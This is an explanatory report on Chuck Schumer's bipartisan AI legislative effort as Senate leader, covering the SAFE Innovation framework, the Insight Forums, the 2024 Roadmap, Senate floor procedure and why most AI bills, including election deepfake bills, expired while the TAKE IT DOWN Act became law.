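# What came of Chuck Schumer's AI effort, and his AI positions as Senate Minority Leader

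## Schumer's AI process and the powers of a Senate leader

Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, was Majority Leader of the United States Senate from January 2021 to January 2025. In the last two of those years he ran a bipartisan effort to write federal law on artificial intelligence. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) called this an unusual priority for a majority leader. Leaders mostly schedule and negotiate over bills that committees have written, but Schumer convened the experts and chose the questions himself. The effort produced a policy report and many bills, few of which became law. Schumer has led the minority since January 2025, and on 1 December 2026 Senate Democrats chose him to lead a new majority from January 2027.

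Schumer announced the plan, which he called the SAFE Innovation framework, on 21 June 2023 in a speech at a Washington think tank. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he put innovation first and named four conditions for it, whose initials spell SAFE. Security meant protecting the country from hostile users of AI and workers from losing their livelihoods to it. Accountability covered harms such as racial bias in hiring and the use of artists' work without credit or pay. Foundations meant democratic institutions, above all elections. Explainability meant that users should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave its answer, though Schumer did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms.

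The second half of the plan was the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door meetings between senators and outside experts. Schumer thought Congress could not learn a fast-moving subject through ordinary committee hearings, where each senator gets about five minutes of questions. He held the forums between September and December 2023 with three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and more than 150 experts took part. The first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of the AFL-CIO and the Writers Guild. Later forums covered work, elections, privacy, copyright, catastrophic risks and national security. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand, though this did not commit them to any particular rule.

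On 15 May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (the Roadmap). It contained no bill text. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that "it's the committees that do the legislating", and he hoped they would get laws passed by the end of the year.

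His aims had narrowed by then, though perhaps less than it seems. In June 2023 he had promised to work for "comprehensive legislation", but warned that success was not guaranteed and that committees would remain the main drivers. By May 2024 he was telling an audience that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). When critics complained that the Roadmap was short of proposals, Schumer answered that he had never meant it to produce legislation directly, according to Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*. It is therefore fair to judge the effort by the goal he set in May 2024, which was to pass some bipartisan AI bills that year.

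### What the Roadmap asked for

The largest request was for money, and press reports disagreed about the amount. Jalonick, writing for the Associated Press, reported a call for at least $32 billion over three years. Roll Call, in *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024), reported $32 billion a year. Roll Call's figure matches the Roadmap, in which the senators wanted Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. The three-year figure does not appear in the document, but may have come from an interview that the four senators gave the day before publication. On the Senate floor, Schumer spoke of a $32 billion "surge" without saying what period it covered.

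The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that reported in 2021. According to Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*, the commission estimated that agencies had spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020 and proposed doubling that amount every year for five years, which gives $32 billion. Actual spending had reached only about $3 billion by fiscal 2023. The senators were asking for roughly a tenfold increase when Congress had capped ordinary spending for the next two years, so they proposed emergency appropriations to fill the gap. Schumer told reporters that he expected about the same amount for defence on top of that.

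The four senators asked for less on elections than Schumer's warnings might suggest. He had said in 2023 that AI could "totally discredit" American elections. In the Roadmap, he and his colleagues encouraged committees and companies to develop watermarks and other ways of tracing where AI-made election content comes from, and encouraged companies to guard against objectively false material before the November vote. They did not call for a ban on election deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio of a person made with AI). The Senate Rules Committee took up three separate election bills on the day the Roadmap came out, two of which contained binding rules. One would have prohibited deceptive AI-made material about candidates for federal office, and the other would have required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. The third bill provided for voluntary guidelines for election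 officials. Schumer strongly supported all three. The Roadmap also supported work on two related problems, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without the subject's consent.

For most other uses of AI, the senators left the rules to the committee that handles each sector. They started from the position that existing consumer protection and civil rights law should apply to AI systems, and asked committees to look for gaps in that law and, where necessary, place requirements on high-risk uses case by case. They sought guardrails for patients and openness about the data behind medical AI in health care, accurate and representative data in finance, and a federal framework for testing self-driving vehicles in transport. The senators firmly supported a comprehensive federal privacy law. They were more tentative about the most capable AI systems, asking committees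 to work out when the law should require testing before release.

The senators attached bill numbers to only a handful of requests. These included the CREATE AI Act, which would establish in law a shared national computing and data resource for researchers, and a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure automation's effect on jobs. Others concerned prize competitions, small-business loans and a study of gaps in financial regulation. None of the provisions they endorsed by number would have placed a new duty on companies developing AI. The senators also did not take up preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption became a central dispute in 2025.

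### What a Majority Leader controls

The next step for any of these ideas was a markup, a meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. If it does, the bill goes onto a calendar, and its prospects depend heavily on the Majority Leader.

The Constitution does not mention Senate party leaders. Each party's senators elect their own leader, and much of the leader's power rests on custom, as the U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders* shows. By custom, only the Majority Leader, or someone acting for him, proposes which bill the Senate should consider next. The presiding officer also calls on him first, so he can offer amendments before anyone else. A senator can sometimes get around him by offering a proposal as an amendment to another bill, since Senate rules often allow amendments on unrelated subjects. But a stand-alone AI bill had little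 chance of a floor vote in 2023 and 2024 unless Schumer wanted one.

Bringing a bill to the floor and passing it are separate steps, and the quick way to do either is by unanimous consent. The leader asks the Senate to take up or pass the bill without a recorded vote, and the Senate does so unless even one senator objects. Most measures reach the floor by consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Senators usually warn of an objection in advance, which is called placing a hold, and the leader then often does not ask for consent.

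The slow route requires overcoming a filibuster, in which senators prevent a vote by keeping debate open. Ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that opponents can filibuster twice, first over whether to take up the bill and then over the bill itself. Each time the leader files to end debate, the Senate normally votes on the second day of session after the filing, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow even if he wins. Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024, so Schumer needed at least nine Republicans to end debate on a contested bill. He also did not control the House of Representatives, where Republicans held the majority and Speaker Mike Johnson set the schedule.

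The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019) describes every day spent on one bill as a day denied to others. A leader therefore bears more responsibility for a bill that never came to a vote if it had 60 supporters, because he chose to spend the time on something else. Without that support, a vote would have taken several days and probably failed, although it would have put every senator on record.

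### What a Minority Leader has left

A Minority Leader does not control the Senate's schedule and cannot bring up a bill of his own against the majority's wishes. His power is mostly to withhold consent, though he still speaks for his party and the Majority Leader consults him on agreements to limit debate.

That power depends on his colleagues. Democrats began 2025 with 47 seats, and 41 senators are enough to sustain a filibuster, so Schumer could lose six of their votes and still block an ordinary bill. He cannot order senators to vote with him, because they also decide whether he keeps the job. The U.S. Senate's *Responsibilities of Majority and Minority Leaders* says a floor leader's position "is not that of an army general". He can persuade them and offer help with committee seats and their own bills.

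The threat of delay is most powerful when Congress has a deadline. Government funding bills and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, both normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party likes to be seen blocking them. A Minority Leader can therefore bargain over what goes into these bills and what stays out. The NDAA matters for AI because members of Congress often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. Several of the AI commission's recommendations had already gone into a defence bill before the commission approved its final report, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*.

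Many of these bargains happen in the lame duck, the weeks between a November election in an even-numbered year and the start of the new Congress in January. When the old Congress adjourns, bills that have not passed die, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The AI bills of 2023 and 2024 had their last chance to pass in the lame duck of late 2024.

The minority cannot use its main power, the filibuster, against a budget reconciliation bill. These bills change taxes, spending or the debt limit, and a simple majority can pass them because the law limits Senate debate on them to 20 hours. Their content is restricted by the Byrd rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes. Any senator can challenge a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to another purpose. If the challenge succeeds, the provision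 is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Overriding the rule takes 60 votes. A minority that cannot stop a reconciliation bill may still be able to remove part of it, either through a challenge or by persuading a few members of the majority to support an amendment. Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 for their first attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

### Kinds of evidence

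Votes and statutes are the firmest evidence of what happened. But a vote for a thousand-page defence bill is weak evidence of a senator's view of one AI clause in it, and a bill that never reaches the floor has no floor vote to examine. Speeches and press releases show the positions Schumer was willing to declare, but they are weaker evidence of his private priorities because a party leader also speaks for his colleagues. It is harder to establish why bills failed, because the evidence comes mainly from journalists, advocates and participants in the talks, many of whom had an interest in who was blamed.

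## What became of the bills

One of the ten bills in the table below is now law. Its chief sponsor was Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress passed it in 2025, after Schumer had lost control of the Senate's schedule. Another bill has passed the Senate twice, but the House has not yet voted on it. The other eight expired with the old Congress on 3 January 2025, without a vote of the full Senate.

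| Bill | What it would do | Furthest point in 2024 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates | Committee approval, 15 May; objection on the floor, 31 July | Expired January 2025 |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require disclaimers on political ads made substantially with AI | Committee approval, 15 May; objection on the floor, 31 July | Expired January 2025 |
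| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Provide voluntary guidelines for election officials | Committee approval, 15 May | Expired January 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Committee approval by voice vote, 31 July | Expired January 2025 |
| CREATE AI Act | Set up shared computing and data for researchers | Committee approval, 19–7, 31 July | Expired January 2025 |
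| VET AI Act | Write voluntary guidelines for outside checks on AI systems | Committee approval by voice vote, 31 July | Expired January 2025 |
| TEST AI Act | Set up federal testbeds for AI systems | Committee approval by voice vote, 31 July | Expired January 2025 |
| PREPARED for AI Act (Peters-Tillis) | Set rules for federal agencies that buy and use AI | Committee approval, 8–3, 31 July | Expired January 2025 |
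| DEFIANCE Act | Let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves | Senate passage, 23 July | New version passed the Senate 13 January 2026; no House vote |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Make it a crime to publish intimate images without consent; make platforms remove them | Senate passage, December | Law since 19 May 2025 |

### The election deepfake ban, step by step

Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act on 12 September 2023. Her cosponsors were the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. According to Tech Policy Press' *Protect Elections From Deceptive AI Act*, the bill would ban distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video about a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could sue whoever distributed it. Parody, satire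 and news reporting would be exempt.

The Rules Committee approved the bill on 15 May 2024. Schumer spoke at the markup about the danger to elections, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, raised free-speech concerns there about the ban and the companion bill on disclaimers.

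On 31 July, with the election less than 100 days away, Klobuchar made a single request that the Senate take up the bill, accept the committee's amended text and pass it, all without debate. The official transcript, the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), records her telling colleagues that eighteen states had already passed laws on AI in elections, and that federal races should not depend on a patchwork of state laws and company promises.

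Fischer objected, saying she shared the concern about election deepfakes but found the bill overly broad. She said it would cover political ads made with ordinary editing software, and that its vague terms would discourage speech protected by the First Amendment. She also complained that it reused parts of the For the People Act, which she called partisan. Klobuchar answered that Hawley, a conservative, would not have backed a radical bill, and that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly. The exemptions for parody and news meet part of Fischer's complaint, but the free-speech problem was real. In October 2024 a federal judge suspended most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment.

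Klobuchar then asked for consent to pass the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which she had written with the Republican Lisa Murkowski. It required only a disclaimer, and she presented it as a way to cover parodies that the ban did not. Her example was a video imitating Kamala Harris's voice that Elon Musk had posted the weekend before. Fischer objected again. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she compares the bill to two earlier failed proposals on political advertising and argues that all of them would put new federal burdens on speech. Klobuchar did not bring up the third election bill that day, which concerned guidelines for officials.

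Schumer could still have scheduled a vote on either bill, but Klobuchar had named only three Republican supporters, and he needed at least nine. Six days earlier he had given floor time to the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill, and pointed out that its 68 cosponsors were more than enough to pass it. (The Congressional Record has the transcript under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), the name of the unrelated bill that carried the text.) So he was willing to give days of floor time to technology legislation when it visibly had the votes, but the election bills did not.

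The law firm Mintz reported in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that Schumer had suggested adding the election bills to a government funding measure due by the end of September. Congress did not add them, and Americans voted on 5 November without either rule in force. The proposed ban expired in January. The tracker Bill Sponsor's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* still lists 15 May as the bill's latest action, because a failed consent request does not advance a bill.

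### The July markups

The Commerce and Homeland Security committees held their AI markups on the same day as Fischer's objections. Commerce was behind schedule because it had pulled several bills from a markup planned for May, including the Future of AI Innovation Act and the CREATE AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024).

Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, and Todd Young had written the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would have given a statutory basis to the US AI Safety Institute, which already existed inside NIST, the federal standards agency. It also asked the institute to write voluntary standards and run a testing programme for companies that make large AI models. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week, the newsletter Transformer reported. The committee also adopted several of Cruz's amendments. One would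 have required the president to forbid federal agencies from advising developers to design AI "in an equitable way" or to assess its effects on different groups. This conflicted with the framework of Schumer, a cosponsor of the bill, which listed racial bias among the harms to address. Other Cruz amendments failed, including one to scrap President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024).

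The CREATE AI Act was the only AI bill at the Commerce markup to get a recorded vote, 19 to 7. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists voice votes for the rest. Under the VET AI Act, NIST would have written voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators, who check a company's claims about its models. The TEST AI Act would have required NIST and the Commerce and Energy departments to set up testbeds. The committee approved it in a block of two dozen bills on varied subjects, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

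Gary Peters, the Democratic chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, brought up the PREPARED for AI Act, which he had introduced in June with Republican Thom Tillis. The bill would have required federal agencies to assess the risks of an AI system before using it where people's rights or safety were at stake, and to write privacy and civil rights terms into their contracts. It would also have barred agencies from using AI to read emotions from faces or to give people social scores. Companies selling high-risk systems to the government would have had to document how they built and tested them, but the bill put no mandate on other private companies.

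Schumer had praised this bill in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation* as "a great example of both sides working together". The committee vote was 8 to 3, with every Republican present opposed. Four absent Republicans also recorded their opposition, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024). No Republican on the committee supported the bill, and Tillis, its one Republican cosponsor, was not a member.

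After a markup, the chair still has to report the bill formally to the Senate, and that took until mid-December. Peters reported his on the 16th. Cantwell reported the TEST AI Act on the 17th, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*, and her own bill on the 18th, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). By then the old Congress had about two weeks left. The Senate could have taken the bills out of committee sooner by unanimous consent, but any senator could have blocked that by objecting.

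On 1 August, the day after the markups, Schumer told the Senate in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts* that "at least five very good AI bills" had seen some movement in two weeks. He did not list the five. The number was modest, since Commerce alone had approved ten AI bills the day before, but "movement" overstated the progress, since the bills he mentioned included the two that Fischer had just blocked.

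A tally like this gives a public awareness campaign the same weight as a criminal offence. Mintz judged that only one of the ten Commerce bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, would have changed substantive law, and that the others covered studies, coordination and training. That is slightly too harsh, because the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, also among the ten, would have required disclosures about AI-generated content and risk assessments from companies deploying the most critical systems. The other eight would have placed no duty on AI companies.

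The AI Safety Institute continued even though the Cantwell-Young bill failed. But no statute protected it, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission.

### Two bills on sexual deepfakes

Dick Durbin of Illinois, the majority whip and Schumer's deputy, introduced the DEFIANCE Act on 30 January 2024. It would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made, distributed or solicited it, or held it in order to distribute it, without that person's consent.

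Durbin asked for unanimous consent on 12 June, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3696* (2024), she supported the bill's aim but warned that it would expose online platforms to lawsuits over images they did not know they were hosting. She preferred a bill by Cruz and Klobuchar, apparently the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Durbin replied that his bill created no liability for platforms, and that a defendant had to know or recklessly disregard that the person shown had not consented. That wording protects a platform that is unaware of an image, although lawyers could argue over when ignorance becomes reckless.

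Schumer became a cosponsor the same day. On 23 July he offered a revised text on Durbin's behalf, and the Senate passed it by voice vote, according to the official bill history on GovInfo. The vote took place late in the evening after most senators had left, so it is evidence that nobody was still objecting but little evidence of how many senators were enthusiastic. The House received the bill the next day and never voted on it. In December 2024 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its lead sponsor in the House, said that Republican leaders were committed to moving it, but it expired a few weeks later.

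Durbin reintroduced the bill on 21 May 2025, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, according to WTFVote's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. The new version sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

The DEFIANCE Act has stalled in the House again. Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". Ocasio-Cortez named the House Judiciary Committee as the bottleneck, the Riverfront Times reported in July 2026. Fight for the Future puts the responsibility on Johnson in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* The Senate's bill is at the House desk, not in committee, so Johnson could call a vote without waiting for Judiciary, though House leaders often defer to committee chairs. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes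 of her exist, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The House had still not voted by early December, and the bill will expire a second time if it doesn't vote before this Congress ends in January.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed more quickly. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and again in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The criminal ban took effect at once, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Platforms that host users' content had a year to set up a process for removal requests, and must now take down an image and its known copies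 within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform rules. Shortly before they took effect on 19 May 2026, it sent reminders to large companies including Meta, TikTok and X (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). It then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, that they risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). It told the sites that its letter was not a formal finding. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites complaints from people whose requests a platform has ignored. Public enforcement so far appears to consist of these letters and requests for complaints, so it is too early to judge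 how well the law works.

Lummis had objected to the DEFIANCE Act because of its burden on platforms, yet Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which regulates them much more directly. Hostility to regulating companies therefore cannot by itself explain why only one of the bills succeeded. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's powerful Republican sponsor and the support of Melania Trump, whom the FTC (2026) thanked when enforcement began, probably mattered more.

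### The defence law and the $32 billion

Schumer's last chance to pass AI legislation in 2024 was the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed on 18 December and President Biden signed on 23 December. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* called its AI clauses the first, and probably the only, that this Congress passed. They required pilot projects on AI in biotechnology and defence manufacturing, an AI course for service members, a working group with allied countries and more computing capacity for the military. Another clause, closer to the safety concerns of the Insight Forums, required a Defense Department council to identify AI models that could endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, develop ways to prevent that, and recommend legislation.

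All of these were instructions to the Defense Department, and most were meant to speed up its use of AI. They set no rules for an employer screening job applicants, a campaign making an advertisement or a company releasing a new model. The next year's defence law went a little further, requiring intelligence agencies to track the safety and fairness of the models they use. But its guardrails also applied to government, and *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) described them as "very limited".

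The proposal to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI fared worse. Congress did not pass the emergency appropriation that the four senators wanted. It did not complete its ordinary spending bills for fiscal 2025 either, and in March 2025 it passed a stopgap that held most agencies near their 2024 budgets for the rest of the fiscal year. The federal budget has no single line for AI, so nobody can state exactly how much of that money went to it, but flat budgets left no room for the tenfold rise that the senators had sought. The National Science Foundation, which funds research across nearly all the sciences, had about $9 billion in total.

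### Whose bills they were

In June 2024 Schumer described his process as the forums first, then the Roadmap, then the committees' work on specific legislation. Only some of the bills followed that order. Klobuchar introduced the election deepfake ban the day before the first AI Insight Forum and eight months before the Roadmap. The CREATE AI Act also predates the forums, and Heinrich, Young and Rounds were already sponsors when they endorsed it in the Roadmap. The TEST AI Act dates from October 2023, the DEFIANCE Act from January 2024 and the Future of AI Innovation Act from that April. Of the bills in the table, only the VET AI Act, the PREPARED for AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act came after the Roadmap.

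Schumer told the Senate on 31 July that the two election bills reflected ideas from the Roadmap, as the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. But for the original text of the ban, at least, the Roadmap must have drawn on the bill. The forums may still have shaped later drafts, and Klobuchar cited agreement at one of them as an argument for acting. Schumer also helped by speaking at the Rules markup and adding his name to other senators' bills. His process seems to have given existing proposals attention and some momentum, but to have originated few of them. He had little to do with the one that became law, which Cruz began and Congress enacted under Republican majorities.

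Several sponsors planned to try again after their bills failed to pass in 2024. Young told Axios that he would reintroduce something very close to the Future of AI Innovation Act and was "happy to call it something else". John Hickenlooper's office made a similar promise about the VET AI Act, as did Ben Ray Luján's about the TEST AI Act. Each bill would have to start again in the Commerce Committee. Cruz, who had helped keep these bills out of the year-end legislation, was about to become the committee's chair.

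## Why no AI package passed in 2024

On 8 May 2024, a week before the Roadmap came out, Schumer was asked in Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad* (2024) what could become law by the end of the year. "Not everything, maybe not most," he answered. By October his hopes depended on a deal among congressional leaders during the lame-duck session. The leaders reached no deal, and the people who took part in the effort or watched it closely disagree about why.

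### The talks with Speaker Johnson

Any deal had to pass the House. On 19 September, Speaker Mike Johnson told Axios (2024) that he was wary of any "red tape" around AI, and he played down the chances of a major bill in the lame-duck session. He was open to some research grants but said, "I don't think we need to be throwing billions of dollars into this." That left little hope for the Roadmap's $32 billion a year. Six days later, Congress recessed until after the election. As members left, Mike Rounds told Axios (2024) that AI measures might still get into a year-end spending package, but that House Republicans were very reluctant to spend money.

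Schumer opened talks anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Steam But Congress To Confront Challenges* (2024) reported on 22 October that he had approached Johnson, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. Around election day, Axios reported that Schumer and Johnson were negotiating a deal that could include some research and development bills. An unnamed source said the talks were going well. Congress was leaving bias, disinformation, copyright and lost jobs for the following year, so even a successful deal would probably have put no new duties on AI companies.

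On 5 November Republicans won the presidency and the Senate and kept the House. In a floor speech on 10 December, Schumer said that he and Johnson had "agreed that all our committees should keep working together" to get AI legislation done by the end of the year (Congressional Record, 2024). He said they felt "quite good about that" until the election, after which Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations". He said he was still talking to Johnson, but now about the next year.

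The speech is good evidence that the talks took place and that Schumer had given up on a 2024 deal eight days before Congress passed the NDAA. It is much weaker evidence of who ended the talks, since he was one of the negotiators and had a failure to explain. In the agreement he described, the two leaders had agreed only to keep committees working, not on the text of a bill. He also blamed two different groups, first saying that Senate Republicans had walked away, then thanking Rounds and Todd Young for their help and saying that a "handful" of Republicans must not stop the Senate from acting.

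### The election

Republicans had less reason to bargain after they won. Axios pointed out in November that they could wait a few weeks and write their own bills. In Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said that Republicans thought the AI Safety Institute's remit was too broad and might "hit pause" on the bill to put the institute into law. The institute had grown out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Republican platform and the incoming president had promised to repeal. A Republican who voted for the bill in December would have been protecting part of that programme.

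But Republicans were already blocking AI bills in July, when Deb Fischer stopped both election bills on the Senate floor. And some Republicans were still trying to pass the institute bill after the election. Rounds added his name to it in those weeks, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI, said he was "highly confident that at least part of it" would advance, perhaps in the NDAA. This evidence contradicts Schumer's broader accusation, though his remark about a handful of senators is more plausible.

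### Ted Cruz's objections

In the week of Schumer's speech, Axios reported that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, had kept lawmakers from adding several AI bills to must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. As the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, he had far more influence over them than his one vote, because negotiators usually leave an unrelated measure out of the NDAA if the senior member of either party on the responsible committee objects.

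Before the committee's markup on 31 July, Cruz filed dozens of amendments, one of which would have replaced the entire Future of AI Innovation Act, the bill to put the institute into law. According to Axios (2024), the replacement was a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations contained in Biden's executive order, the White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights (a set of principles) or any similar document. Congress would also have had to approve all major AI rules from the Commerce Department. No other senator backed the amendment, and it failed. It was aimed at federal rules, unlike the moratorium on state AI laws that Cruz supported in 2025.

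Cruz gave his reasons in an opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said the committee was taking its first steps towards "heavy-handed AI regulation" on the European model. He accused large AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding the result. He called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its own regulation, and said it would protect "large, powerful, incumbent companies" from competition and drive innovation to China. He wanted Congress to keep AI legislation "incremental and targeted", like his own TAKE IT DOWN Act. MeriTalk also quoted him as objecting to a "radical AI Safety Institute" that he said White House appointees and large technology companies would control.

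"Heavy-handed" is a poor description of a bill that provided for voluntary standards and testing. The charge of capture is harder to dismiss, because Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter in October supporting the institute, and a company that helps to write a voluntary standard could benefit if the government later made it compulsory. However, small technology companies supported the institute too. Young said in December that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the bill, which is hard to reconcile with Cruz's statement.

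Cruz stated his case four months before the talks failed, so he did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. His role in the private December negotiations is less certain, and reporters did not name the other holdouts.

Money was a separate obstacle. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS that Republicans "never ever want to sign on to anything that might spend money". He was exaggerating, since Obernolte was sponsoring one of the bills, but Johnson had made a similar objection to the billions in proposed spending. Money does not explain Cruz's position on the institute, because that bill included no dedicated funding. Foster said the bill was "just noise" without more money.

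### The calendar

Schumer launched his plan in June 2023, about eighteen months before that Congress ended, and the Roadmap appeared almost eleven months later. The Commerce Committee then postponed its markup several times because of disagreements over policy and scheduling, and voted just before the August recess. By mid-November, 24 legislative days were left, according to Axios, and the Democrats' main priority was to confirm as many of Biden's judicial nominees as possible. In his speech of 10 December, Schumer turned to AI only after discussing two nominations to the National Labor Relations Board and a disaster aid package.

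Confirming judges was a reasonable use of the time. Democrats could do it with the simple majority they held until January, whereas a contested AI bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and then had to pass the House.

Still, the shortage of days does not fully explain why no package passed. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act that December, and an AI measure inside the annual defence bill, the NDAA, would have needed no floor time of its own. The House Science Committee had approved the CREATE AI Act in September, and Axios listed it among the top contenders for inclusion in the NDAA. The short calendar mattered because some senators objected and Schumer had few days left to overcome their objections.

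Schumer may also have counted on the lame-duck session from early on. Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Axios in July that November and December had "always been the window for eventual compromise on AI legislation". The risk was that whoever won the election might prefer to delay legislation further.

Some critics thought the forums had wasted time. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called them "a stalling tactic" in comments collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Schumer probably did not mean to stall, since he later pushed for a deal. But several of the main bills existed before the Roadmap, and committees could have started on them sooner. Kak and West also complained of an "industry-dominated process". Like Cruz, they were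 suspicious of the large companies, but they wanted much stronger rules than he did.

### Bills without floor votes

The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) and twelve allied organisations put more of the responsibility on Schumer. In a letter to him dated 4 August 2025, they argued that large technology companies tend to lose public votes and win in private, and that good bills had died, "including under your leadership", because they never got a public vote.

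Their three examples were competition and privacy bills, not the AI bills of 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the two competition bills in early 2022. The Open App Markets Act, approved 20 to 2, would have loosened large companies' control of app stores, and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, approved 16 to 6, would have stopped dominant platforms from favouring their own products. The third bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have stopped police from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It passed the House in 2024 but never got a Senate vote.

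According to the letter, Schumer held back the two competition bills because he lacked confidence in the counts of senators who would vote for them. Amy Klobuchar, Elizabeth Warren and three Republicans told him the bills had enough votes to pass. The Senate did not vote on them, so it is hard to say who was right.

The criticism fits the 2024 AI bills only in part, since the election bills lacked the visible support that won the Kids Online Safety Act its floor time. The Future of AI Innovation Act is a better example for the critics. Four Republicans sponsored it, and although Schumer needed at least nine, others might have voted for it. Axios had suggested before the election that Schumer might force a vote on his own package to highlight Republican inaction if the talks with Johnson failed, but he did not. A vote would have taken days and could not have produced a law without Johnson,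 but it would have shown whether Cruz spoke for a handful of senators or for much of his party.

### The closed doors

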